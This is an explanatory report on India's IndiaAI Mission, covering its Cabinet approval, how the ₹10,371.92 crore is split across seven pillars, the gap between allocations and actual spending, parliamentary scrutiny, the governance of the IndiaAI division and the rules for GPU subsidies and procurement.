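# The IndiaAI Mission's Approval, Budget and Governance

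## What the Cabinet approved in March 2024

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme for artificial intelligence (AI). It subsidises computing power, funds Indian AI models and applications, opens up public data, trains students, backs startups and pays for work on AI safety. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so the outlay is about ₹103.7 billion. At the Reserve Bank of India's rate for that day, ₹82.7785 to the dollar (2024), this is about $1.25 billion, which matches the figure in Xinhua's *Indian gov't approves 1.25 bln USD investment in AI projects* (2024).

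### Who decides, and what a "mission" is

The Union Cabinet, the group of senior ministers chaired by the Prime Minister, sets the purpose, implementing body and maximum government spending for a programme of this kind. Responsibility then passes to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which makes and carries out national policy on electronics, information technology and most internet matters.

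Cabinet approval does not by itself release money. Parliament has to provide it each year, and the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2025-26)* (2025) includes MeitY's account of the process. The divisions that run each scheme estimate what they need. The ministry's finance staff check the estimates against past spending and the approved outlay, and the Secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, chairs a meeting on them. The Ministry of Finance then sets a total, usually below what MeitY asked for, and MeitY divides it among its schemes. The request goes to Parliament as Demand No. 27, where the Standing Committee, whose members come from both houses, examines it and the lower house votes on it. For 2025–26 MeitY asked for ₹28,223.78 crore in total and received ₹26,026.25 crore. The Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore is therefore a ceiling,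 and the Mission competes with MeitY's other schemes for funding each year.

"Mission" has a fairly specific meaning in Indian administration. IDR's *India's mission-mode schemes* defines such programmes as government initiatives that pursue high-priority outcomes within a set period, with dedicated resources, streamlined processes and close monitoring. The national sanitation campaign (Swachh Bharat) and the drinking-water programme (Jal Jeevan) are well-known examples. The term also has roots in the National e-Governance Plan, which had 44 "mission mode" projects. According to the Centre for Innovations in Public Systems (CIPS), these were to have clear objectives, timelines, milestones and measurable outcomes.

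The IndiaAI Mission has a fixed term, a budget and a dedicated implementing body. It is weaker on measurable outcomes, at least in the text the government released on the day of the approval, which sets a numerical target only for computing hardware. MeitY gave the Standing Committee a fuller list of targets in early 2025. IDR also warns that mission-mode programmes favour outputs that officials can easily count, such as toilets built, over outcomes such as whether people keep using them. Its examples do not include AI, but the number of computer chips is a similar kind of output.

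### From the National Program on AI to seven working groups

The Mission had several predecessors. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) dates AI's emergence as a national priority to a 2018 strategy from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. MeitY later began a National Program on AI. Digital India's *National Program on Artificial Intelligence* lists its four components: a National Centre on AI, a Data Management Office, skills training and Responsible AI.

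MeitY then set up seven working groups, drawn from universities and industry, to design a larger programme called IndiaAI that would complement the National Program and fill its gaps. P J Narayanan of IIIT Hyderabad, a technical university, chaired the first group, and its members included people from Microsoft, Intel and the industry association NASSCOM. The groups submitted their report on 13 October 2023 to Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT. Singal (2023) reported in *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre* that Chandrasekhar regarded it as a roadmap for the country's AI ecosystem.

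The table sets the subjects in the IndiaAI expert group report beside the pillars, as the government calls the Mission's seven components.

| Working group (October 2023) | Main proposal | Nearest pillar (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of Excellence | Three research centres at leading academic institutions, each with partner organisations | None of that name; the Innovation Centre comes closest |
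| India Dataset Platform | A single platform for finding and linking data from many ministries | Datasets Platform |
| National Data Management Office | An independent agency for government data standards | None |
| Future Design | Funding and support for AI startups | Startup Financing |
| FutureSkills | Model curricula, fellowships and teacher training | FutureSkills |
| Future Labs Compute | Public AI computing at five locations, plus an AI marketplace | Compute Capacity |
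| Semicon IndiaAI Chipsets | Incentives for Indian firms to design AI chips | None |

Datasets, startups, skills and computing carried over directly, and skills kept its name. The computing group wanted online marketplaces offering AI services and pre-trained models, and the Cabinet included one in the Compute pillar. The Cabinet specified computing capacity by number of chips, whereas the group had used petaflops, a unit of computing speed, proposing 3,000 for the main infrastructure and further capacity for running finished models.

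The Finance Minister had already announced the Centres of Excellence in the 2023–24 budget speech, so the working group's task was to detail how they would operate. It wanted each centre to cover half its own costs within three years and all its costs within five.

Two of the working groups' subjects, the National Data Management Office and AI chips, did not become pillars. The third group envisioned the office with a chief executive, six divisions and a matching data unit inside every ministry, and expected it to work "like a regulator in several respects". The Cabinet approved the data platform without it, though a Data Management Office remains on Digital India's list of components for the older National Program. As for chips, Chandrasekhar had already told reporters in October 2023 that IndiaAI would support their development together with the government's semiconductor programme, which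 has its own line in MeitY's budget, separate from the Mission's.

The Cabinet also added three pillars that had no working group of their own. The Innovation Centre was to build indigenous foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that others can adapt to particular tasks. The Application Development Initiative took up public problems in fields such as health and farming, some of which the report had assigned to the Centres of Excellence. The third pillar, Safe and Trusted AI, was not an entirely new subject, because Responsible AI was already a component of the National Program and the 2023 report touched on AI ethics in its chapters on skills and computing.

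### The decision of 7 March 2024

According to the announcement on PMIndia, the Prime Minister's official website, the Cabinet approved a "comprehensive national-level IndiaAI mission" with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, under the slogans of making AI in India and making AI work for India. It assigned implementation to the IndiaAI Independent Business Division (IndiaAI IBD), a unit of Digital India Corporation, which is a government company under MeitY. It also set a target of at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most large AI models, to be provided through public-private partnership.

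That text omits the five-year term, which appears in a companion release of the same day. The Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024) spreads the money over "the next five years". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) confirmed the term to Parliament on 20 December in a written answer, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), which also gives the split between pillars. A five-year term starting at the approval would end in March 2029.

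The announcement left most of the methods open, including who would own the GPUs, what form startup funding would take and how officials would choose projects. MeitY filled in these points over the following two years. In the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the ministry said the Mission's initial phase was spent on institutional setup, consultation and drafting guidelines, and that activity picked up only later. A description of the pillars therefore has to combine the Cabinet's wording with what MeitY has since told Parliament. The targets in the next part, except the one for GPUs, come from the list MeitY gave the Standing Committee in early 2025.

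### The seven pillars

IndiaAI Compute Capacity, which has the largest share of the outlay, offers GPUs at reduced prices. Startups, small businesses, researchers, universities, students and government bodies can apply. The government approves private cloud companies, which rent out GPU time through an online portal. Nineteen companies bid in the first round. By March 2026 there were 14 approved providers, with data centres in cities such as Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Noida, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a written answer in Hindi whose title means "Implementation of the IndiaAI Mission". A Press Information Bureau backgrounder of October 2025 put the number of GPUs at 38,000, almost four times the original target. That figure measures the common facility's capacity, not how much of it people use.

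The IndiaAI Innovation Centre funds Indian large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and smaller models in fields such as healthcare. On the day of approval, the Press Information Bureau described the centre as a future "leading academic institution" that would retain top researchers. By early 2025 MeitY was describing something closer to a competition, and on 30 January it published a call for proposals that offered money and GPU time to startups and research teams. It had received 67 proposals by 15 February, 22 for large language or multimodal models and 45 for specialised ones. The target is models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that cover the major Indian languages. MeitY had chosen twelve teams by March 2026.

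This pillar's name has changed along with its method. In its answer of March 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology lists an "IndiaAI Foundation Model" pillar with exactly the allocation that the Innovation Centre had before, and many people now call it the Foundation Models pillar. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology still used the older name for the same pillar at the end of that month.

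The IndiaAI Datasets Platform is a single site where Indian startups and researchers can find non-personal data, much of it from government. The IndiaAI IBD builds the platform, and state departments can share their own data there and use data shared by others. MeitY also plans "AI Curation Units" in 50 ministries and departments. These seem to be the closest remaining equivalent of the data units that the working group wanted in every ministry, although MeitY does not make that connection.

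Under the IndiaAI Application Development Initiative, central ministries, state departments and other institutions submit problems, and the Mission supports people who can solve them with AI, mostly through open competitions. An innovation challenge that began in August 2024 covered healthcare, agriculture, governance, learning disabilities, and climate change and disasters. It drew about 900 applications from companies, students, non-profits and others. A separate hackathon on cybercrime drew 263 responses. The ministry counted 30 approvals by March 2026, against a target of 25 applied projects.

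IndiaAI FutureSkills funds fellowships for undergraduate, master's and doctoral students working on AI and sets up laboratories for introductory courses in data and AI in India's smaller urban centres, officially called "Tier 2 and Tier 3" cities. *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) dated 11 December 2024, describes plans to support 400 undergraduates and 500 master's students a year and to open a first batch of 27 laboratories with a government training institute. The overall target is 5,000 students and 200 laboratories. By March 2026 the 27 laboratories were in place and MeitY had identified sites for 543 more, which would take the total well beyond the target if it builds them all.

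IndiaAI Startup Financing is meant to finance 1,050 AI companies, at every stage from product development to commercial sale. Of the mission's components, it had the least settled method when approved. The Cabinet promised "streamlined access to funding" without choosing between grants, loans and shareholdings, and nine months later the ministry was still consulting on a scheme for pre-seed, seed and growth-stage companies. The companion release of March 2024 also mentions funding for industry-led projects with a social purpose.

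Safe and Trusted AI has by far the smallest budget of the mission's pillars. It funds tools and frameworks for responsible AI, self-assessment checklists for developers, and guidelines. Universities and other organisations apply through public calls, and MeitY chose eight projects in the first round. The ministry has told Parliament that anyone will be able to use the resulting tools through the AI marketplace. The Cabinet's description gives the pillar no power to inspect an AI system or stop its release.

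### The Mission and the INDIAai portal

The Mission is easy to confuse with INDIAai, the National AI Portal of India, a website that is almost four years older. Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the minister for electronics and IT, launched the portal on 30 May 2020, as Pandey reported in *Shri Ravi Shankar Prasad, Honorable Union Minister launches National AI Portal India*. MeitY built it with the IT industry, and the ministry's National e-Governance Division and NASSCOM were to run it jointly. The portal is a publication whose contents include articles, news, research reports, case studies, accounts of government initiatives and reader submissions, according to the Digital India Corporation's *National AI Portal*.

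The ₹10,371.92 crore is for the IndiaAI Mission. The IndiaAI portal was running long before the Cabinet approved that money, but the two are easily confused. The portal moved from its first web address to one under the IndiaAI name, and the Mission's GPU booking service is now on the same domain. Some online reference pages even date the portal to the Cabinet decision. The 2023 working groups also used "IndiaAI" for the whole programme they were designing, and the division inside Digital India Corporation has the same name.

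## How the money is divided and how much has been spent

Three of the seven pillars account for more than four-fifths of the Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore budget. The percentages in the table are calculated from the full breakdown that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave Parliament in December 2024.

| Component | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
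| Innovation Centre (now also called Foundation Models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

The allocation for overheads equals 1% of the seven pillars' combined allocation and is five times the allocation for Safe and Trusted AI. FutureSkills is funded for eight years, but the Mission runs for five, so some of FutureSkills' ₹882.94 crore may be paid out after March 2029.

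These allocations are plans for the whole term, and spending by pillar is harder to find. A later parliamentary answer, on 13 February 2026, repeated the allocations and added the cash IndiaAI had received each year, but according to veda.ng it did not show what each pillar had spent. The spending figures below therefore cover the whole Mission.

### From outlay to spending

India's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and the government publishes three figures for a scheme for each year. The budget estimate is the sum provided at the start of the year. The revised estimate is the government's corrected figure, published with the next budget, before the year ends. The actual is what the scheme spent.

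The Ministry of Finance controls both the budget estimate and the revised estimate. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Finance Ministry cuts funding at the revised stage for schemes that have spent little in the first half of the year. A scheme that expects to run short can ask for more at that stage.

The rules for releasing cash also make it hard to build up a reserve. MeitY pays grants in instalments, close to when the recipient needs them. In schemes with more than ₹100 crore a year, any balance an implementing agency has left unspent on 31 March lapses to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. The Mission keeps that part of its five-year ceiling, but MeitY has to obtain the money again in a later budget, with a weaker spending record.

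The Standing Committee published the Mission's figures in March 2026:

| Financial year | MeitY's request (₹ crore) | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

In its first full year the Mission spent 3.5% of its original budget and 11% of the much smaller revised budget. Spending rose more than thirteenfold in the first nine months of 2025–26, but from a very low base. By the end of December 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the Mission had spent ₹276.10 crore, or 2.7% of the outlay.

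The figure for 2025–26 leaves out the last quarter, when MeitY organised the India AI Impact Summit, a large international event held in New Delhi in February 2026. To use the whole revised estimate, the Mission would have needed to spend ₹543 crore from January to March, about twice what it spent in the previous nine months. The February 2026 budget papers included the final spending figure for 2024–25, so on the same schedule the final figure for 2025–26 should appear in early 2027.

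Even if the Mission spent all ₹800 crore in 2025–26 and all ₹1,000 crore in 2026–27, its total by March 2027 would be about ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay. Spending the remaining ₹8,553 crore or so by March 2029 would take almost ₹4,300 crore a year, more than four times the 2026–27 budget. Excluding the whole FutureSkills allocation, which has a longer funding period, would still leave about ₹3,800 crore a year to spend.

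### The ₹800 crore that was not spent

Some press coverage puts the Mission's spending at about three times the official figure. Storyboard18 quoted a commentator, Kumar, as saying that "only about ₹800 crore was spent" of the ₹2,000 crore allocated for 2025–26. Verma wrote in *Budget 2026* that the Mission had used only 40% of that year's budget. Both figures come from the revised estimate, which set a new spending limit at 40% of the original budget when the year still had some weeks to run. Actual spending by the end of December was 13% of the original budget.

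A revised estimate is easily mistaken for actual spending, because analysts sometimes use it as a stand-in until the actual figure is available. In *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a briefing for the research organisation PRS Legislative Research, Menon (2026) includes a chart that labels the Mission's revised estimate of ₹800 crore as actual expenditure, with a note beneath it explaining the substitution. Das (2026), in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*, distinguishes the two figures and puts actual spending at about ₹257 crore.

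### Subsidies allocated but not yet paid

The Mission has promised far more than it has paid out. In spring 2026, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* page on the Mission's computing portal listed a running total of ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies awarded to GPU users. That is 29% of the Compute pillar's five-year allocation and nearly five times what the entire Mission had spent by December 2025.

The two figures may be so far apart because the portal counts awards before the money is spent. Its list of awards gives the length of each project and the date by which the applicant must start using the GPUs. If the government pays the subsidy as users consume computing time, an award made in March for a year-long project starting in May would add its full value to the portal's total at once, but cost nothing until the next financial year. The gap would widen further if a team started late or used less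 than it asked for.

This is an inference from the portal's design. MeitY did not mention any delay between allocating and paying subsidies when it explained the low spending to the Standing Committee. Such a delay also could not explain all of the low spending, since more than half the outlay belongs to other pillars.

Published accounts sometimes confuse allocations with payments too. In February 2026, *India AI Mission*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, described more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed". The Mission could not have paid that much under its approved budgets, since actual spending for 2024–25 and the whole revised estimate for 2025–26 total only ₹819 crore. The commentary was almost certainly describing allocations.

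In August, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reported that the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, or about 9.3 million, for 237 projects. A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. This total probably does not cover the same awards as the portal's, because dividing the portal's rupees by ANI's hours gives a subsidy of more than ₹1,400 an hour, for chips that the government says it offers at ₹65 an hour.

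The subsidies on the portal in spring 2026 exceeded the ₹1,000 crore budgeted for all seven pillars in 2026–27. If users draw on them quickly, MeitY will need a bigger revised estimate, but the finance ministry cut the estimate in the past two years.

### Parliament's criticism and MeitY's reply

The Standing Committee's Ninth Report, presented in March 2025, covered the 2025–26 budget, and its Twenty-Fourth Report, presented on 16 March 2026, covered the 2026–27 budget. The ministry has to respond to each report within three months. It accepted eight of the Ninth Report's twelve recommendations and gave interim replies to the other four, and the final statement on them reached Parliament in December 2025.

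Underspending was a main theme of the second report. When the committee questioned MeitY's officials on 24 February 2026, its chairperson, Nishikant Dubey, asked them to explain the reduced allocations and the poor use of funds. Members also asked why the ministry was late in procuring the 10,000 GPUs it had promised. The government was by then advertising more than 38,000 GPUs, but these belong to the approved cloud companies.

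The Standing Committee noted that the Mission had spent only 32% of its revised estimate by the end of December and had received half of what MeitY wanted for 2026–27. The Committee called the cuts to the Mission and three other programmes "massive pruning" and was concerned that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to provide the necessary funds.

MeitY replied that the Mission was only in its second year, pointed to the initial setup phase, and said that the February summit had affected the timing of spending. It told the committee that it had already met many of its targets for 2025–26, but did not say which. The targets included 10,000 GPUs, support for 100 startups and 120 teaching laboratories.

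This explanation fits the first year well, because the government was still receiving bids from computing providers in November 2024 and consulting on how to finance startups in December. It is less convincing for the second year, since MeitY asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26 and presumably expected to spend it.

Underspending is common among MeitY's schemes, but the Mission's is unusually severe. The ministry as a whole had spent 64% of its revised estimate by the end of December, twice the Mission's share. In 2024–25 the government's main semiconductor programme did almost as badly as the Mission, spending 9% of its original budget. Menon attributes this to the programme paying companies only after they meet agreed targets.

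Accounts differ on why the 2026–27 budget is so small. Das reported that the finance ministry had halved it because spending had been low. TelecomLive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reports that officials called the cut part of a deliberate strategy, and that experts warned India could fall behind without larger and steadier public investment. MeitY had requested ₹2,000 crore, so it probably did not plan the cut, though the finance ministry may have. MeitY has said that it can ask for more money during the year. But the Mission is not among the five schemes that MeitY told the committee it was prioritising in 2026–27, which include semiconductors, electronic components and cybersecurity.

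In its formal recommendation on the Mission, the committee raises concerns about the development of an Indian "sovereign" AI model, the cost of hardware, supply delays, the electricity and water that data centres consume, and a new tax holiday for foreign cloud companies. It asks MeitY to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts, among others, but offers little on how to speed up spending.

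### The dispute over compute's share

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the Mission puts too much into computing and too little into data. He applies a common test for subsidies, which is whether the thing would happen without public money. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls steeply every year as chips and software improve, and he expects large companies to keep pushing it down whether or not India pays them. GPUs also lose their value within a few years. By contrast, he argues, data on India's 22 officially scheduled languages and hundreds of others gives the country a real advantage over richer competitors.

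In the pillar table, compute receives 23 times as much as the Datasets Platform, which gives this argument some support. But that comparison understates the Mission's work on data. MeitY's 2025–26 targets for the Foundation Models pillar included gathering and labelling data in 12 languages, which would not be paid for from the Datasets Platform's 1.9%. The point about ageing chips is also weakened because the Mission mostly subsidises time on private companies' GPUs, and the companies bear the loss in value. It applies more strongly to the 3,000 GPUs that MeitY plans to add as "sovereign" infrastructure.

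The Press Information Bureau justifies the spending as a way to widen access. It argues that in many countries a few corporations hold most of the advanced computing infrastructure and so influence who gets to innovate, whereas the Mission makes this infrastructure available to others at ₹65 an hour. A general fall in prices would not remove that imbalance, because the large corporations would also pay less, and it would come too late for a team that needs to train a model this year.

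The Takshashila Institution thinks the computing subsidy has two other likely purposes, which are to create demand for data centres in India and to support uses that the government considers a priority. It expects the new tax concessions for data centres to have a much broader effect on demand than the subsidy. On priority uses, it found that more than 85% of the subsidy had gone to Indian generative AI models, from developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. It also said that the mission's other pillars did not seem to be getting much funding.

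Given that 85%, much of the disagreement seems to be about whether India should build its own large models. Compute and the Innovation Centre together have 63% of the outlay, and both now largely serve that aim. People who want India to have these models will find it hard to object to a large computing budget, because training requires one, while those who would rather see Indian companies adapt existing models have reason to question both allocations. Without spending figures for each pillar, neither side can show how far the actual split differs from the planned one.

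### Proposals for a larger budget

*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that computing providers and advanced-technology companies were seeking to double the Mission's outlay, to pay for more GPUs and bring in more startups. Doubling would bring the outlay to a little over ₹20,000 crore. A senior official told Das and Aryan that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. Kumar later complained in the Storyboard18 article that "mid-year signals" of an expansion to ₹20,000 crore had given way to a smaller budget.

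The ₹20,000 crore figure came up again in September 2026, in discussions of a fund for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. This proposal was separate from industry's 2025 proposal and had not changed the Mission's reported outlay by late autumn. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) still described a ₹10,371 crore Mission in October, and Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) rounded the sum up to ₹10,372 crore on 9 November.

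Some of the Mission's targets have grown while its overall outlay has stayed the same. In the list that MeitY gave the Standing Committee in early 2026, the FutureSkills targets had risen from 5,000 students to 13,500 and from 200 laboratories to 570.

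## Who runs the IndiaAI division and how it decides

The IndiaAI Independent Business Division (IBD) is part of Digital India Corporation (DIC) and not a separate legal body, though it has its own chief executive, accounts and recruitment. Its top posts go to government officials who usually hold another senior job as well.

### The company and its seven divisions

DIC is a not-for-profit company that MeitY set up under Section 8 of the Companies Act 2013, so it must put any profit back into its stated purpose and cannot pay dividends. It began as Media Lab Asia, a research venture with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and took its present name in September 2017.

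Digital India Corporation's *Organization Profile* lists IndiaAI as one of seven Independent Business Divisions. The others are the National e-Governance Division, the citizen-engagement platform MyGov, the MeitY Startup Hub, the India Semiconductor Mission, the language-technology division Bhashini, and a division that develops and deploys technology. The profile also mentions the company's practical advantage of being able to recruit from the private market as well as from government.

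Sources differ slightly on where IndiaAI sits. In December 2024 MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that the division was under DIC. The following month, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) placed it under DIC "under Ministry of Electronics and IT". Some secondary accounts leave out the company. For example, Vision IAS's *Parliamentary Standing Committee Report Analyses Performance of IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates, puts the division directly under MeitY. These accounts are compatible because the ministry created the company, but DIC matters legally because a division can normally enter contracts only in its company's name.

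In practice, "independent" means that the division manages its money from day to day, while MeitY supplies the money and checks how it was spent. This is clearest in job advertisements. In February 2025 Digital India Corporation (2025) advertised for a general manager of finance to prepare IndiaAI's annual budget, pass money to the pillars, keep the books and pay the staff. The manager would also send MeitY "utilisation certificates", which account for the division's use of each grant, and deal with internal auditors and the Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor.

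The division also runs its own tenders. In November 2025, Digital India Corporation (2025) sought a general manager for computing who would decide how to structure the partnership with private companies, draft requests for proposals, manage the bidding and enforce the contracts. However, MeitY describes this work as its own, stating in a January 2025 release that it published the first GPU tender "through" the division.

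Hiring seems to have moved from Digital India Corporation to the IndiaAI division. In December 2023, more than two months before the Cabinet approved the Mission, the company was recruiting 14 people for IndiaAI, and the company's policy governed where they could be posted (Digital India Corporation, 2023). By 2025, the advertisements referred to IndiaAI's policy and gave the division's human resources office as the contact.

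The role of DIC's board is less clear. Under Indian company law, a board exercises the company's powers unless it delegates them, so DIC's directors presumably delegated some of these powers to IndiaAI. No public document seems to show which ones, or how large a contract the division can sign without approval from the board or MeitY.

### The chief executive, the chief operating officer and their staff

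In January 2025 Abhishek Singh was chief executive of IndiaAI and also held one of MeitY's most senior posts, additional secretary. Kavita Bhatia was chief operating officer (COO). Nand Kumarum, the head of DIC, also ran the National e-Governance Division, one of the company's six other divisions.

Both of IndiaAI's top posts changed hands in mid-2026. On 5 June the Mission announced that Saurabh Vijay had joined as chief executive and that Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary in MeitY, had become COO (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Vijay also heads the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. He was previously the senior expenditure official in Maharashtra's state finance department, which is relevant experience for a programme that has struggled to spend its budget. There was no sign of a further change as of early December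 2026.

MeitY's political and administrative heads are also publicly involved. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, personally announced the results of the first GPU tender and the call for AI models. In November 2026 the ministry's Secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a set of language and speech models built with the Mission's support, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

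Below the COO are general managers, each responsible for a function such as finance or a pillar such as computing, and another layer of staff reports to them. In November 2025, for example, Digital India Corporation (2025) advertised for a deputy general manager for startups, to work under a general manager for startups. The structure planned in the December 2023 recruitment round was flatter, with even the legal and marketing managers reporting to the chief executive. That round also included posts for an ethics officer and for an India Data Officer to head the National Data Management Office, which the Cabinet later left out of the Mission's pillars.

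The computing post may have been hard to fill. Its advertisement is dated November 2025, but its reference number belongs to the 2024 series and comes just after that of the finance post advertised in February 2025. The division was probably readvertising the job. If so, it may have had no permanent manager for its largest pillar for much of the time it was signing up GPU suppliers, though someone else may have been covering the role.

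The government often gives an official a second post, which Indian administrators call "additional charge". In March 2025, Amitabh Nag, the head of Bhashini, also became director of IndiaAI's Datasets Platform and Application Development Initiative. Inc42's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag Gets Additional Charge As Director Of IndiaAI* notes that he was also a director at DIC. The two IndiaAI pillars have a combined budget of ₹888.60 crore, 8.6% of the Mission's outlay.

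This practice has some advantages. Nag already worked on Indian-language technology, which depends on the kind of data the platform collects, and an official with a senior post in MeitY can probably get an answer from the ministry faster than an outsider could. But Vijay has to divide his time between a five-year programme and an identity system that most of the country relies on, and if the two conflict, the identity system will very likely take priority.

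Continuity is also a concern. The Mission announced a new chief executive and a new COO on the same day, just under halfway through its term. Their staff may not provide much institutional memory either, because the advertised posts are temporary contracts that IndiaAI can end with a month's notice or a month's pay.

There seems to be no public record of the IndiaAI Mission having a governing board or an "empowered committee" of senior officials with delegated authority to approve spending, as some government programmes do. In December 2024, MeitY described the structure to Parliament in a single sentence naming the division and DIC. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had opportunities to ask for more detail during the six sittings it held for its AI inquiry between January 2025 and March 2026.

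### Approving a request for computing time

Most applicants deal with the division through its computing portal. They log in with a government digital identity, register and upload proof of eligibility, which officials check. Applicants then submit a project proposal covering the technical approach, the expected impact and an estimated bill.

According to IndiaAI, the portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. Larger requests go to a committee known as PMEC, whose initials sources expand differently. Applicants can submit these larger requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and PMEC publishes the list of approved users on the 10th of the next month, or on the next working day. An answer should take about two weeks for a request submitted on the 25th and about 40 days for one submitted on the 1st. Someone who just misses the window has to wait about six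 weeks. Successful applicants must start using the service within 30 days or the approval expires.

A server with eight GPUs would take 625 hours, or 26 days, to run 5,000 GPU-hours. The cost depends on the chip. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) puts the average of the lowest bids at ₹115 per GPU-hour, so 5,000 hours would cost ₹5.75 lakh (a lakh is 100,000). With the standard 40% subsidy, the Mission would pay ₹2.3 lakh and the user ₹3.45 lakh. On a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used to train large models, the total would be ₹8.5 lakh at the lowest hourly price bid in January 2025.

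Five thousand GPU-hours is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but far too little for the large models that the Mission wants. Soket AI, a Bengaluru startup that the Mission supports, reportedly has access to 1,536 H100s, which would use up that amount in a little over three hours.

Almost all of the ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies listed on the portal in spring 2026 must have come from requests large enough to need PMEC's approval. The portal has listed 197 users. If each had received one automatic approval for the eight-chip H100 server, at a 40% subsidy, the Mission would have committed less than ₹7 crore.

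Despite this, there seems to be no public list of PMEC's members. The portal gives the committee's timetable but not its membership or how it ranks competing requests. MeitY can publish such details, as it did in April 2026 when it named the chairperson and members of TPEC, a committee that only gives advice (MeitY, 2026).

### Is approval slow, and is the portal underused?

The portal does not publish actual waiting times, so it is hard to tell whether PMEC keeps to its timetable. Parliament's criticism has been about late hardware and low spending, and MeitY does not seem to have responded publicly to any complaint about the committee's speed. The timetable is reasonable for a year-long project, but a startup that needs to run one large experiment this week may prefer to pay the market price.

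The small number of users is a poor measure of how much the facility's more than 38,000 GPUs are used, because one model developer can take more than a thousand of them. The figures on awards do not help much either, because they disagree. The GPU-hours that ANI reported in August 2026 would keep the whole facility busy for only ten days, while the subsidies listed on the portal would buy roughly four months of its full capacity, even at the full average price of ₹115 an hour. MeitY would need to publish the hours actually used to settle the question.

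In a written reply to the lower house, MeitY broke down 190 approved projects, which appear to be mostly or entirely computing projects. Government bodies had 78, startups and small businesses 46, and researchers and academic institutions 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*. Government bodies had the most projects of these three groups, although the Mission mainly presents the computing facility as help for startups and universities. The order by value is probably different, because much of the subsidy goes to a few companies training large models.

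### Choosing the cloud suppliers

The division chooses suppliers through a more conventional process, which MeitY has described in some detail. The division invited bids on 16 August 2024 and received 19. Thirteen bidders met the minimum requirements and gave presentations to a technical evaluation committee, which passed ten. Officials opened those ten companies' price offers on 22 January 2025, and the minister announced the successful bidders on 30 January. The announcement does not name the committee's members.

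Among the companies that passed the technical stage, price decided which were approved. For each type of chip, the company with the lowest bid, known as "L1" in Indian procurement, joined the approved list first. Other bidders for that type could join if they matched its price. A company that passed the technical stage therefore gained nothing by offering a better service at a higher price. The approvals last 36 months and may be extended by 12.

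This rule produced some low prices. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, offered a single H100 (in the SXM version, for large servers) at ₹170 an hour, against a listed market price of ₹480. The largest advertised discounts may be overstated, though, because MeitY gives a market price of ₹11,208 an hour for eight of the same chips, nearly three times as much per chip as it gives for one. E2E's offer for eight therefore looks like an 88% discount, but the discount would be about 65% if measured against eight times the single-chip market price.

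The lowest bid could also be high. For a different version of the H100 (PCIe), the winning price was ₹252 an hour for one chip but ₹9,966 an hour for a group of eight, almost five times as much per chip. Perhaps only one company bid for the group of eight, in which case the rule would have had little effect.

In March 2025 MeitY told Parliament that the approved companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at the lowest rates, down from more than 18,000 announced in January. Some bidders may have declined to match the winning prices. By then the division had opened the list to new companies every quarter, provided they matched or undercut the existing rates. This should keep prices from rising as new suppliers join, but it could deter companies with newer, more expensive chips.

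### Choosing the teams that build models

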